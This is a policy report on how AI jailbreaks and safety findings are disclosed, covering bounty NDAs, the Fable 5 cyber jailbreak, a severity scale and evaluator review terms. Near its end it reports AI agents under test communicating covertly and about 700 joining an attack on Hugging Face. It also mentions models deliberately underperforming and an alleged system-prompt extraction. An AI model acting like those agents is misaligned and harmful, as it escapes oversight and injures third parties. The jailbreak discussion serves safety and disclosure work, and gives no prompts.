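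There is very little evidence yet about how well FLARE-AI works. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the developers then changed confusing parts of the form. At launch, the public site was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues left it to future research to measure whether the tool leads to more reports or better coordination. There seem to be no public figures on how many people have used it or how many flaws companies have fixed as a result. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave noted a month after the launch that the project still depended on AI companies choosing to take part.

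## AI bug bounties whose secrecy has no end date

A researcher who finds a reliable way to get help with biological weapons from an AI model can earn up to $50,000 by reporting it to OpenAI, or up to $35,000 from Anthropic. Both companies require an NDA first, and neither has announced when it expires. Some bounties for ordinary software already had similar terms, and researchers had complained about them for years.

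### Zoom's offer in 2019

On 26 March 2019 Jonathan Leitschuh, a security researcher, told the video-calling company Zoom about a flaw in its Mac software. The flaw let a website open the Zoom app on a visitor's computer and turn on the camera without permission. Uninstalling the app didn't help, because Zoom left behind a small web server that could reinstall it. Leitschuh suggested a quick fix and set a 90-day deadline.

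Zoom offered a bounty to the researcher who found a flaw in its Mac software. According to his timeline, reproduced by Santa Clara University, he declined because the company's policy would have stopped him from disclosing the flaw even after a patch. CyberScoop's *Zoom flaw could enable hackers to activate Mac webcams without permission* reports that Zoom said the NDA was standard practice.

With 18 days left, Zoom explained the repair it was planning, and Leitschuh easily found ways around it. On day 90 he found that Zoom had made only the quick fix he first suggested, according to his account in Schneier (2019), *Zoom Vulnerability*. After he published, people criticised the leftover web server and Zoom announced a patch for it. If he had taken the bounty, he could not have warned users that the first repair was inadequate.

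Leitschuh could refuse the bounty and still publish because he had found the flaw before anyone asked him to sign. Researchers who join a private bounty accept its terms before they start looking, so they promise to keep quiet about flaws whose importance they can't yet judge. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, told TechTarget that some companies were tricking researchers into signing NDAs for "private" bounties that had no other participants.

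Legal scholars have also criticised these contracts. Elazari (2018) argued in *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy* that companies needed to improve their standard terms for bounties to give researchers the legal safety they advertised. The technology lawyer Kendra Albert went further in a 2025 conference talk, *Everything Old Is New Again*, arguing that a permanent NDA breaks the bargain behind coordinated disclosure because the researcher still gives the vendor time but never gets to publish. Albert wants bounty platforms to ban such agreements.

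Albert also thinks that some of these terms are unenforceable, but that is of limited use to a researcher who can't afford to test them in court. Boots kept the Synthroid paper from being published for more than two years without suing anyone.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI has used the same sentence in several biology bounties: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." (A completion is the model's answer.) The sentence appeared in *Bio bug bounty* (2025), which offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could get a model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions, and again a month later in *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025).

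OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the challenge to five biology questions. Participants had to find a single prompt that would get all five answered in a fresh conversation without triggering OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI invited biological-risk testers it already trusted and vetted other applicants. It promised $25,000 to the first person to succeed and nothing to anyone who succeeded later, though the NDA covered their findings too.

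On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned this bounty into an ongoing private programme covering GPT-5.6 and later models. It doubled the reward to $50,000 and kept the NDA.

Anthropic runs its programme through HackerOne. Participants try to get past Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic built to block help with CBRN weapons. They receive free access to a model with the current filters and a list of harmful biological questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) allows them to say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose almost anything else, including the questions, details of the filters and any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones".

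Anthropic, however, may publish whatever participants submit, with no time limit and no further obligation to them. Boots had a similar advantage over Betty Dong in the Synthroid dispute.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Vetted applicants and invited testers | Applicants Anthropic accepts |
| What earns the top reward | A universal jailbreak that beats a fixed biology challenge | A new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to harmful biological questions |
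| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Publishing after a fix | No exception announced | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Telling governments or other AI companies | No exception announced | No exception announced |
| Who grades the report | OpenAI | Anthropic, using an internal rubric |

The companies summarise their NDAs on these pages but don't publish the contracts, which could contain undisclosed exceptions. The current challenges in both programmes concern biology, although people often call them CBRN bounties, so a jailbreak that produced only chemical weapon instructions would probably not qualify for the main reward from either company.

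Neither company appears to have relaxed these terms since August 2026. In November OpenAI raised its maximum reward for security flaws to $172,000 with bonuses, but the changes described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) concern software, not jailbreaks. The same month, Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadlines, giving other organisations 30 days to repair a serious flaw. Those deadlines generally don't cover bugs that outsiders report to Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. A biological jailbreak in Anthropic's own model can therefore still stay secret indefinitely.

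Anthropic's terms for ordinary security flaws are much more generous. In the rules of its public security bounty, the company supports researchers' right to publish, asks them to coordinate the timing, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. But researchers still have to wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before publishing, and the company sets no deadline for sending it.

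### Why a company might want secrecy after a fix

To win one of these bounties, a researcher has to extract answers that the safeguards are supposed to block. Those answers remain dangerous even after the company fixes the model. Even the list of questions could help an attacker, since it may reveal which steps in making a weapon the company's specialists worry about most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has already been teaching its members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons, explosives and planning attacks.

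A fix may also stop only the reported examples, and a short description of the method might then be enough for a skilled reader to make a new version of the jailbreak. This makes Anthropic's ban on disclosing even resolved jailbreaks more reasonable than it first looks.

Similar models may also stay exposed, and an attacker needs only one that is still vulnerable. The company that received the report doesn't know when other developers will be ready for publication.

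Some testing would also be hard to arrange without an NDA. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited outsiders to attack filters that the company had not yet deployed publicly, and the current programme occasionally does the same. If participants could talk freely, attackers could learn about these defences before their release. Anthropic's report on the safeguards lists acquiring someone else's unpublished universal jailbreak as one way an attacker could get sustained help from a model, though the company considers this unlikely.

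Together these are strong reasons to keep the prompts and answers secret, probably forever, but much weaker reasons to stop a researcher from saying, a year after the fix, that a model had a universal jailbreak and that the company took six weeks to block it. The danger to similar models is also a reason to tell their developers quickly, which the current terms do not clearly allow.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* gives a general account of one of the company's own bounties, including the number of active participants (183), the number of forbidden questions (ten), the model they attacked and the standard for success. Outsiders learned something useful about the test without learning how to carry out the attacks. Under the current NDA, though, Anthropic alone decides which results to describe this way.

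### What Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to

Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that researchers should keep a dangerous jailbreak private while the company fixes it. They object to secrecy that continues after the fix, which they think protects companies' reputations more than it protects the public. Because so little becomes public, governments and users can't tell how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies fix them.

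Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say it is legally unclear whether a participant may report the same jailbreak to a second company whose model is vulnerable. Joining both bounties might not solve the problem, because the participant would then have to comply with two NDAs. The companies can share jailbreaks with each other through an agreement brokered by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use this agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it.

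Another complaint is that companies grade reports about their own products. They like to announce that a model withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to find that a jailbreak falls just short of universal. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that, despite those contacts, developers dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

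A company can reasonably keep part of its rubric private, because a precise description of a dangerous biological answer would itself be dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for enough detail that a specialist could judge whether a report qualifies. They would let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include each such case in published statistics. This seems like a good arrangement because the company keeps the final decision, but others can see if it habitually grades reports too low.

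The NDAs may also drive away capable testers. Some people post their jailbreaks on X instead of joining a bounty, and one Hacker News user wrote that signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". A few forum comments aren't enough to estimate how many people stay away, and the company running the bounty can't count those people either. A bounty with few successful entries is therefore weaker evidence of a safe model than it appears.

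Researchers outside the bounties can report some CBRN jailbreaks directly to Anthropic, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate the problem when they write that these researchers have nowhere to safely disclose one to developers. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) offers a public form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats, and mentions no NDA. Anthropic also gives an email address for jailbreaks in the rules of its security bounty. On neither page does Anthropic promise payment for these reports or say when the researcher may publish.

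OpenAI doesn't seem to have an equivalent. When OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems in March, it put jailbreaks out of scope and invited researchers to apply to its private programmes.

### A narrower NDA

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let participants publish a high-level account after a fix or a disclosure period. Participants could also notify governments and report a jailbreak to every developer whose models it affected.

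The disclosure period matters most when a company doesn't produce a fix, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say how long it should be. They also don't specify how much detail a "high-level" description can contain. This is easier to settle by considering each part of a report separately.

Suppose Nadia discovers a universal jailbreak on 2 February 2027 that makes two companies' models give detailed help with biological weapons. That day, she reports it privately to both companies, alerts the government office responsible for biological threats, and sets a publication date of 3 May, 90 days later.

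| Part of the report | When Nadia could publish it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| That a jailbreak exists | At once, without naming the companies | People already know that researchers keep finding universal jailbreaks |
| Severity | Broadly at once, with test results on 3 May | A general warning is useful early, but exact success rates would help attackers decide whether to persist |
| Affected models | Once both companies have a fix, or on 3 May | An attacker could switch to a vulnerable model |
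| General method | On 3 May if new versions rarely work, otherwise on a second fixed date | A description could help people get around a partial fix |
| Exact prompts | Never | Small changes might make them work again |
| The models' answers | Never | Blocking the jailbreak doesn't make weapon instructions harmless |

Google's Project Zero names the vulnerable product within about a week of reporting a flaw, but Nadia has good reason to wait. Before a fix, the name of a vulnerable model is more useful to someone seeking weapon instructions than the name of a vulnerable program usually is to a hacker. The person seeking instructions can switch within minutes to any model that will provide them, while a hacker attacking a document viewer needs victims who use it.

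Suppose the first company blocks the jailbreak by 20 February and the second has not done so by 3 May. Nadia would name both models and say that the second remained vulnerable, but withhold the method. This carries some risk, because attackers would know which model to target. But if she said nothing, the second company could go on delaying without its customers or most governments knowing. The companies and a trusted outside expert could still have the full prompts and check her claims.

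Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have Nadia wait for a fix or the end of the period before saying anything publicly. That is probably too cautious for a notice that names nobody. But if everyone knew she tested only one company's models, such a notice would still reveal the company, and she should wait.

SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. An early version with some filters switched off rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. SecureBio sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described the weakness and the repair on 2 December, 33 days after the preliminary findings, in a summary that gave no prompts or answers.

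This was easier than disclosing a jailbreak in a model already on sale. Fully safeguarded versions had refused the requests throughout, so users were never exposed to the weakness. Still, it is a good example of how much a researcher can tell the public about a biological safeguard without explaining how to defeat it.

### Companies that exclude jailbreaks

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. These programmes cover conventional security problems, such as flaws that let someone steal company data or get into another user's account. A researcher who finds a jailbreak in one of their models doesn't have to sign a bounty NDA, but may have nobody to report it to.

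In a table of what its bounty would accept, Google (2023) included hidden instructions that change a victim's account, but excluded jailbreaks in a user's "own session". This makes sense for a security bounty, which pays people to find ways that one user can harm another. Someone who jailbreaks a model in his own session harms nobody else there, but he may harm many people later if the model has taught him to make a weapon.

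Google regards fixing jailbreaks as long-term work unsuited to a disclosure programme, so it asks users to report bad answers through its products instead. SecurityWeek reports that Google wants these reports to include the model, the context and other technical data, which would help its staff reproduce the problem.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools. They could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but got no acknowledgement and no way to track the report. A separate form for illegal content carried a warning that Google might take no action. Neither tool let them explain a method that worked across many questions. They also dispute that fixes have to take so long.

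Even if Google is right about how long the work takes, its staff would presumably do it better with good examples from outsiders. Google seems to accept this to some extent, since *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes its plan to give selected researchers grants to study kinds of flaw that its bounty excluded, including jailbreaks.

A better argument for excluding jailbreaks from a public bounty is that most of them don't matter much. OpenAI's examples are getting a model to use rude language or repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine. If a company paid for every such report, its staff would have little time for serious ones. But a company could solve this by accepting only universal jailbreaks in a few dangerous subjects, as Anthropic already does for biology through its public form.

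### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over much of this work. It would accept reports all year, check who submitted them and have submitters sign the narrower NDA. Its staff would grade each jailbreak against a rubric written with all the leading developers, and outside specialists would examine the most dangerous answers. The clearinghouse would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish with credit, pay them from a fund financed by the companies, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occurred, how severe they were and how long each model took to fix.

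This would remove the worst conflict of interest, because the company with the flaw would no longer grade it or decide when the public could hear of it. Warning other companies would also be much easier. FLARE-AI already passes some reports to CERT/CC, but it has no bounty fund and no rubric for weapon-related answers.

The proposed clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models and some of the most dangerous answers extracted from them, so it would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. It could reduce the danger by deleting the answers once specialists had graded them. Before the first urgent report arrived, its founders would also have to decide which governments to notify, since the US government failed to arrange selective sharing of the H5N1 papers in time. If the companies supplied all the money, they could threaten to withdraw it when the statistics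 were unflattering, unless they had committed it several years ahead.

OpenAI and Anthropic could fix the most obvious problem with their bounties without waiting for a clearinghouse. They could let participants publish a general account of a jailbreak 90 days after reporting it, with the prompts and answers removed. They could also give themselves 30 days to object to particular details and treat silence after that as consent, much as sponsors of university research lose the right to object to a paper when the review period ends.

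## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak and the reporting channel that followed

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic opened a separate reporting channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A few weeks earlier, it had withdrawn two of its newest models because of a government order over one such jailbreak. Almost nobody who publicly debated that jailbreak had read the report describing it.

### Withdrawal after three days

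Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with extra classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

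| Date in 2026 | Event | Who gave this account |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5 | Press reports |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic withdraws both models | Anthropic, with a US official confirming the order |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations | Anthropic |
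| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic |

Most of this timeline comes from Anthropic, because the government said very little. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the order's existence, and calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Press reports, including Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), attribute the order to officials' alarm over a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the prospect of Chinese access to Mythos.

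The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce most likely used a 2018 law that lets it tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. Anthropic said its letter gave no specific details of the security concern. George Davida made the same complaint about his secrecy order in 1978.

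### Who had read Amazon's report

Amazon's researchers were the first to know about the jailbreak. It is unclear who learned of it next. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that nobody outside the companies knew when Amazon first contacted Anthropic or why it had tested Fable 5. Amazon called officials on the night of Thursday, 11 June, and shared its report, according to a press account quoted in Feedbagel's *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5*. Unless Amazon had found the jailbreak before the release, Anthropic had at most two days' notice before the government heard of it, which would be very little time even for a company that runs its product on its own servers.

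The public learned of the jailbreak on 12 June from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, but that it had reviewed a report it believed was behind the order. Anthropic also gave the report to Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty specialist who runs Luta Security.

Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. She thought that it showed ordinary defensive work and that the order was misguided. She was well qualified to judge, having advised the Commerce Department and helped write the international standards on disclosing flaws. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic had chosen her, and nobody else could check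 her reading. The administration dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. Her politics have no bearing on whether she understood the report, but officials would have found it harder to dismiss a reviewer they had agreed to beforehand.

Nearly 150 security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report when they signed. Their letter is therefore almost no evidence of how serious this jailbreak was, though it is good evidence of how much defenders value these models.

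Anthropic's description of the jailbreak changed. On 12 June it said it had seen the jailbreak used to identify a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on this kind of code. Anthropic wrote the first statement within hours of receiving the order and may have been in a hurry. Still, readers could not notice the omission while Amazon's report stayed private.

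Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new. The tests don't show what the jailbreak could have done with harder targets. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed the safeguards were extremely strong. Outsiders could not test the first claim because Fable 5 was offline, and they know the researchers' opinion only from Anthropic.

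Amazon or the Commerce Department could have released much more without helping attackers. A one-page summary could have stated how many tasks the researchers tried, how often they succeeded, and whether weaker models could do the same. Specialists could then have debated the evidence rather than whom to trust.

### The fix and its cost

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and those go to an older, weaker model. Moussouris had predicted this in June, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she complained that the new safeguards were slowing down the people who repair software. A company may reasonably leave a minor jailbreak partly open to keep its product useful, which is another reason not to make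 publication wait for a complete fix.

Moussouris described the jailbreak publicly on 15 June, about two weeks before the new classifier was in place. That would ordinarily have been a serious breach of an embargo, but nobody outside Anthropic could use the description against Fable 5 because the company had already withdrawn the model. Taking a model offline protects against a published jailbreak immediately, an option that makers of installed software don't usually have. But every legitimate user lost almost three weeks of access, so withdrawal makes sense only for jailbreaks much worse than this one seems to have been.

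### Claims that anyone could read

Other people publicly announced jailbreaks of Fable 5 that week. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* describes posts by a researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator. He claimed to have got Fable 5 to answer questions on sensitive cybersecurity and chemistry topics, and he published what he said were its internal instructions. Anthropic has not confirmed they are genuine. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic replied that the demonstration had not got past its classifiers.

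Anthropic's reply could well be correct. A model can discuss a sensitive subject without giving the help that the classifiers are meant to block, and a screenshot rarely shows enough to tell the difference. But the public could assess Pliny's claims little better than Amazon's. Pliny's readers could see some of the output but couldn't tell whether it was dangerous, and hardly anyone could read Amazon's report, which apparently had enough detail for Anthropic to reproduce the results. In both cases, the public relied mainly on Anthropic, the model's developer, for information about how serious the problem was.

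### How the severity scale works

Anthropic argued that the dispute arose partly because the industry has no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic published in early July, has four criteria.

| Criterion | High score | Low score |
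|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even expert attackers | Attackers can get the same help from existing tools |
| Breadth | It works for many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works within a try or two, and the model does most of the work | It takes many tries by somebody skilled at prompting |
| Discoverability | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential |

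Capability gain concerns skill at hacking and ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models, so a jailbreak could be very useful to an expert hacker who does not know how to make it work.

The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor can raise the calculated level, for example because no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it.

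*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while getting a model to reproduce a harmless database attack from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Anthropic's most useful example is Log4Shell, the flaw that led China's government to punish Alibaba Cloud in 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a serious rating, because attackers would have gained a way into software all over the world. A jailbreak that produces the same output today is rated CJS-0, because attackers gain nothing from it now that every security scanner detects the flaw.

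Amazon's jailbreak would probably rate CJS-0 too, judging by Anthropic's tests, in which weaker models could do everything in the report. The government presumably saw more danger in it, but with a shared scale the two sides would at least have had to say which criterion they disagreed about.

### Could a rating set the length of an embargo?

A CJS-0 jailbreak, the lowest level on the scale, gives attackers nothing they can't already get, so a researcher has no security reason to keep it secret.

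It is harder to set an embargo length for higher ratings. As with software flaws, severity makes a fix more urgent but also makes early publication more dangerous. The length of an embargo should depend mainly on how long the repair takes, but repair time counts in the scale only as a reason to raise a rating. Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how fast it responds, but has not proposed a publication date for any level. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that somebody is using to cripple a power grid, it promises to start work on temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

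The discoverability score would also cause trouble. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak in an afternoon and reports it only to Anthropic. It would score zero for discoverability because a trusted person is keeping it confidential. If she posted it online, it would get full marks, even though finding it independently would take the same effort either way. A company that ranked repairs by total score would give less priority to jailbreaks reported confidentially, even when other people were likely to rediscover them within days. It would be better to score how much effort the discovery took and record separately who knows about it.

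A company that scores jailbreaks of its own model has the same conflict of interest as one that grades reports for its own bounty.

The scale could play a larger part in deciding when researchers may release details they have withheld. Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak on 1 September that makes a model find flaws no other public model can find. She publishes a general account 90 days later, on 30 November, but withholds the prompts. By the following June, several freely available models can find the same flaws without a jailbreak, so the capability gain has fallen to zero. She could then publish the prompts too, provided an independent tester had confirmed that they didn't work on newer, more capable models. Regular reassessment would allow the secrecy to end without relying on the company's goodwill.

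Anthropic still describes the scale as an early draft. Nobody, including Anthropic, seems to have published ratings of real jailbreaks since July, so it is too early to say whether two assessors would give the same jailbreak the same score.

### The HackerOne programme

On 30 June, Anthropic announced a new channel on HackerOne where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic said it was also forming a team to monitor its most important reporting channels around the clock. In its announcements, it did not mention an NDA, which its biology bounty requires. Nor did it mention a reward, a deadline for its reply or a date after which researchers may publish.

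The best guide to what Anthropic expects is its rules for ordinary security flaws, which support publication once the researcher and the company agree on the timing. The rules also let researchers warn other companies, and in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each of them.

But "agreed timing" is a time limit only if the rules specify what happens when the two sides don't agree. If a researcher reports a jailbreak on 1 September and proposes to publish on 1 December, Anthropic could ask for longer without naming a date. She would then have to keep waiting or break the rules. An agreed-timing rule therefore has the same weakness as a contract that requires the company's consent to publish, although she risks less by publishing anyway if she has signed no NDA.

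Letting researchers publish a general account after 90 days would solve this problem and improve the biology bounty. Anthropic already sets deadlines for other organisations when Claude finds flaws in their software, so it can hardly object to them in principle.

Anthropic has made a clearer promise to the government, saying it will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards for testing, and take part in the software vulnerability clearinghouse that President Trump ordered on 2 June. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, reports that the deadline for setting up the clearinghouse passed in early July. It quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, who feared the result would look like a clearinghouse but function "like a committee".

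The promise would mean more if Anthropic defined "significant" and "quickly". For example, it could commit to reporting anything rated CJS-2 or above within 72 hours. Officials would then be less likely to hear of the next serious jailbreak from one of Anthropic's business partners.

### What the public learned about GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, eight days after Fable 5 came back. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had examined it beforehand with special access. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, some of which kept working through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. Its testers often developed one in only hours.

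The public learned of these findings on launch day from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests. By late October, AISI had published nothing about GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards on its own blog, though it sometimes publishes such results itself. In the spring, it had reported a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI also disclosed that a configuration problem had prevented it from checking OpenAI's final fix, a detail that a company might prefer to leave out.

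*GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security company Penligent, adds that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the ones AISI reported, and it expects people to find more. Neither Penligent nor *Policy Pulse* repeats any prompts or explains how the jailbreaks worked, but customers could still learn which subject was affected, how broad the jailbreaks were and how long they took to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be free to publish roughly the same kind of information about biological jailbreaks.

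OpenAI reports that it used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That search seems less thorough given that outside experts could develop one in an afternoon.

*Policy Pulse* considers AISI's findings arguably worse than Amazon's, because the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks were universal and let the model write exploits on its own. But the White House had approved OpenAI's wider release on 8 July, after an earlier preview limited to government-vetted partners. An important difference is that AISI reported its jailbreaks before the launch, when OpenAI could work on them without taking away anyone's access. That is a good reason to test early, but it doesn't explain why a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing Fable 5.

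AISI's results also show the problem with Anthropic's discoverability score. The draft scale would give a jailbreak a zero for as long as AISI kept it confidential, even if testers had found it within hours. AISI's special access probably helped, and an ordinary attacker might need much longer. But a government deciding how urgently to act would want to know how quickly testers found the jailbreak, and the score would not reflect that.

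## AI companies' review of outside evaluators' reports

OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute special access so it could test GPT-5.6 Sol before launch. Private evaluators get similar access under contracts that usually give the AI company some say over what the evaluators publish. One of the best known is METR, a non-profit that measures how difficult a task AI models can complete on their own. METR chooses its own methods and conclusions, but as late as June 2026 it needed OpenAI's approval to publish a report on one of OpenAI's models.

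### From early access to a published report

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the usual arrangement. The evaluator signs an NDA, and OpenAI provides an early version of the model, sometimes without its safeguards, because evaluators learn little about what a model could do if it refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI also shows some evaluators the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can reveal that the model is deliberately underperforming. The evaluator tests the model and writes a report. OpenAI reviews the draft for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and the evaluator can publish once OpenAI approves.

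OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators and says that payment never depends on the results. METR accepts no payment but does take free model access and credits, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

### What OpenAI's contracts say

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts in November 2025. One requires evaluators to get written approval before any publication or disclosure. It treats the output of "Non-Public Models" as confidential, along with anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the evaluator's proposed publication date, and the definition applies to each version separately.

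If an evaluator finds that an early version of a model hides its mistakes, and OpenAI retrains the model before launch, the finding stays confidential after the launch unless OpenAI allows publication. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra described a weakness in an early version, presumably with OpenAI's agreement.

Another excerpt, apparently from a different kind of agreement, ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. This limit is better than a bounty NDA with no announced end date, but a finding published after two years would often describe a model that OpenAI had already replaced. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 15 months after METR's report on GPT-5.

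The excerpts include no deadline for OpenAI to respond to a request for approval. One of them also makes the contract's terms confidential. There seems to be no public case of OpenAI blocking an evaluator's whole report, but an evaluator whose report was blocked might not be free to say so.

### METR's report on GPT-5

METR published its GPT-5 report in August 2025, after OpenAI reviewed it. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR said the published version left out details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought the review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

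METR disclosed the same arrangement in its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In the second report, METR (2026) wrote that OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval of this post" because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Lawyers can check a draft for trade secrets, but it is less clear why the communications team, which is responsible for the company's public image, also needs to approve it.

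### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, investigate at its offices for six days. The researchers published their report on 26 August, ten days after their last visit, whereas many universities give a sponsor 30 days for review alone.

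*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The agreement ruled out assessing whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

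The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Almost everything they learned was non-public, so OpenAI could have removed most of the report. Their main protection was a statement on the first page about whether OpenAI had made any important redactions that the report did not mention, and they wrote that it had not.

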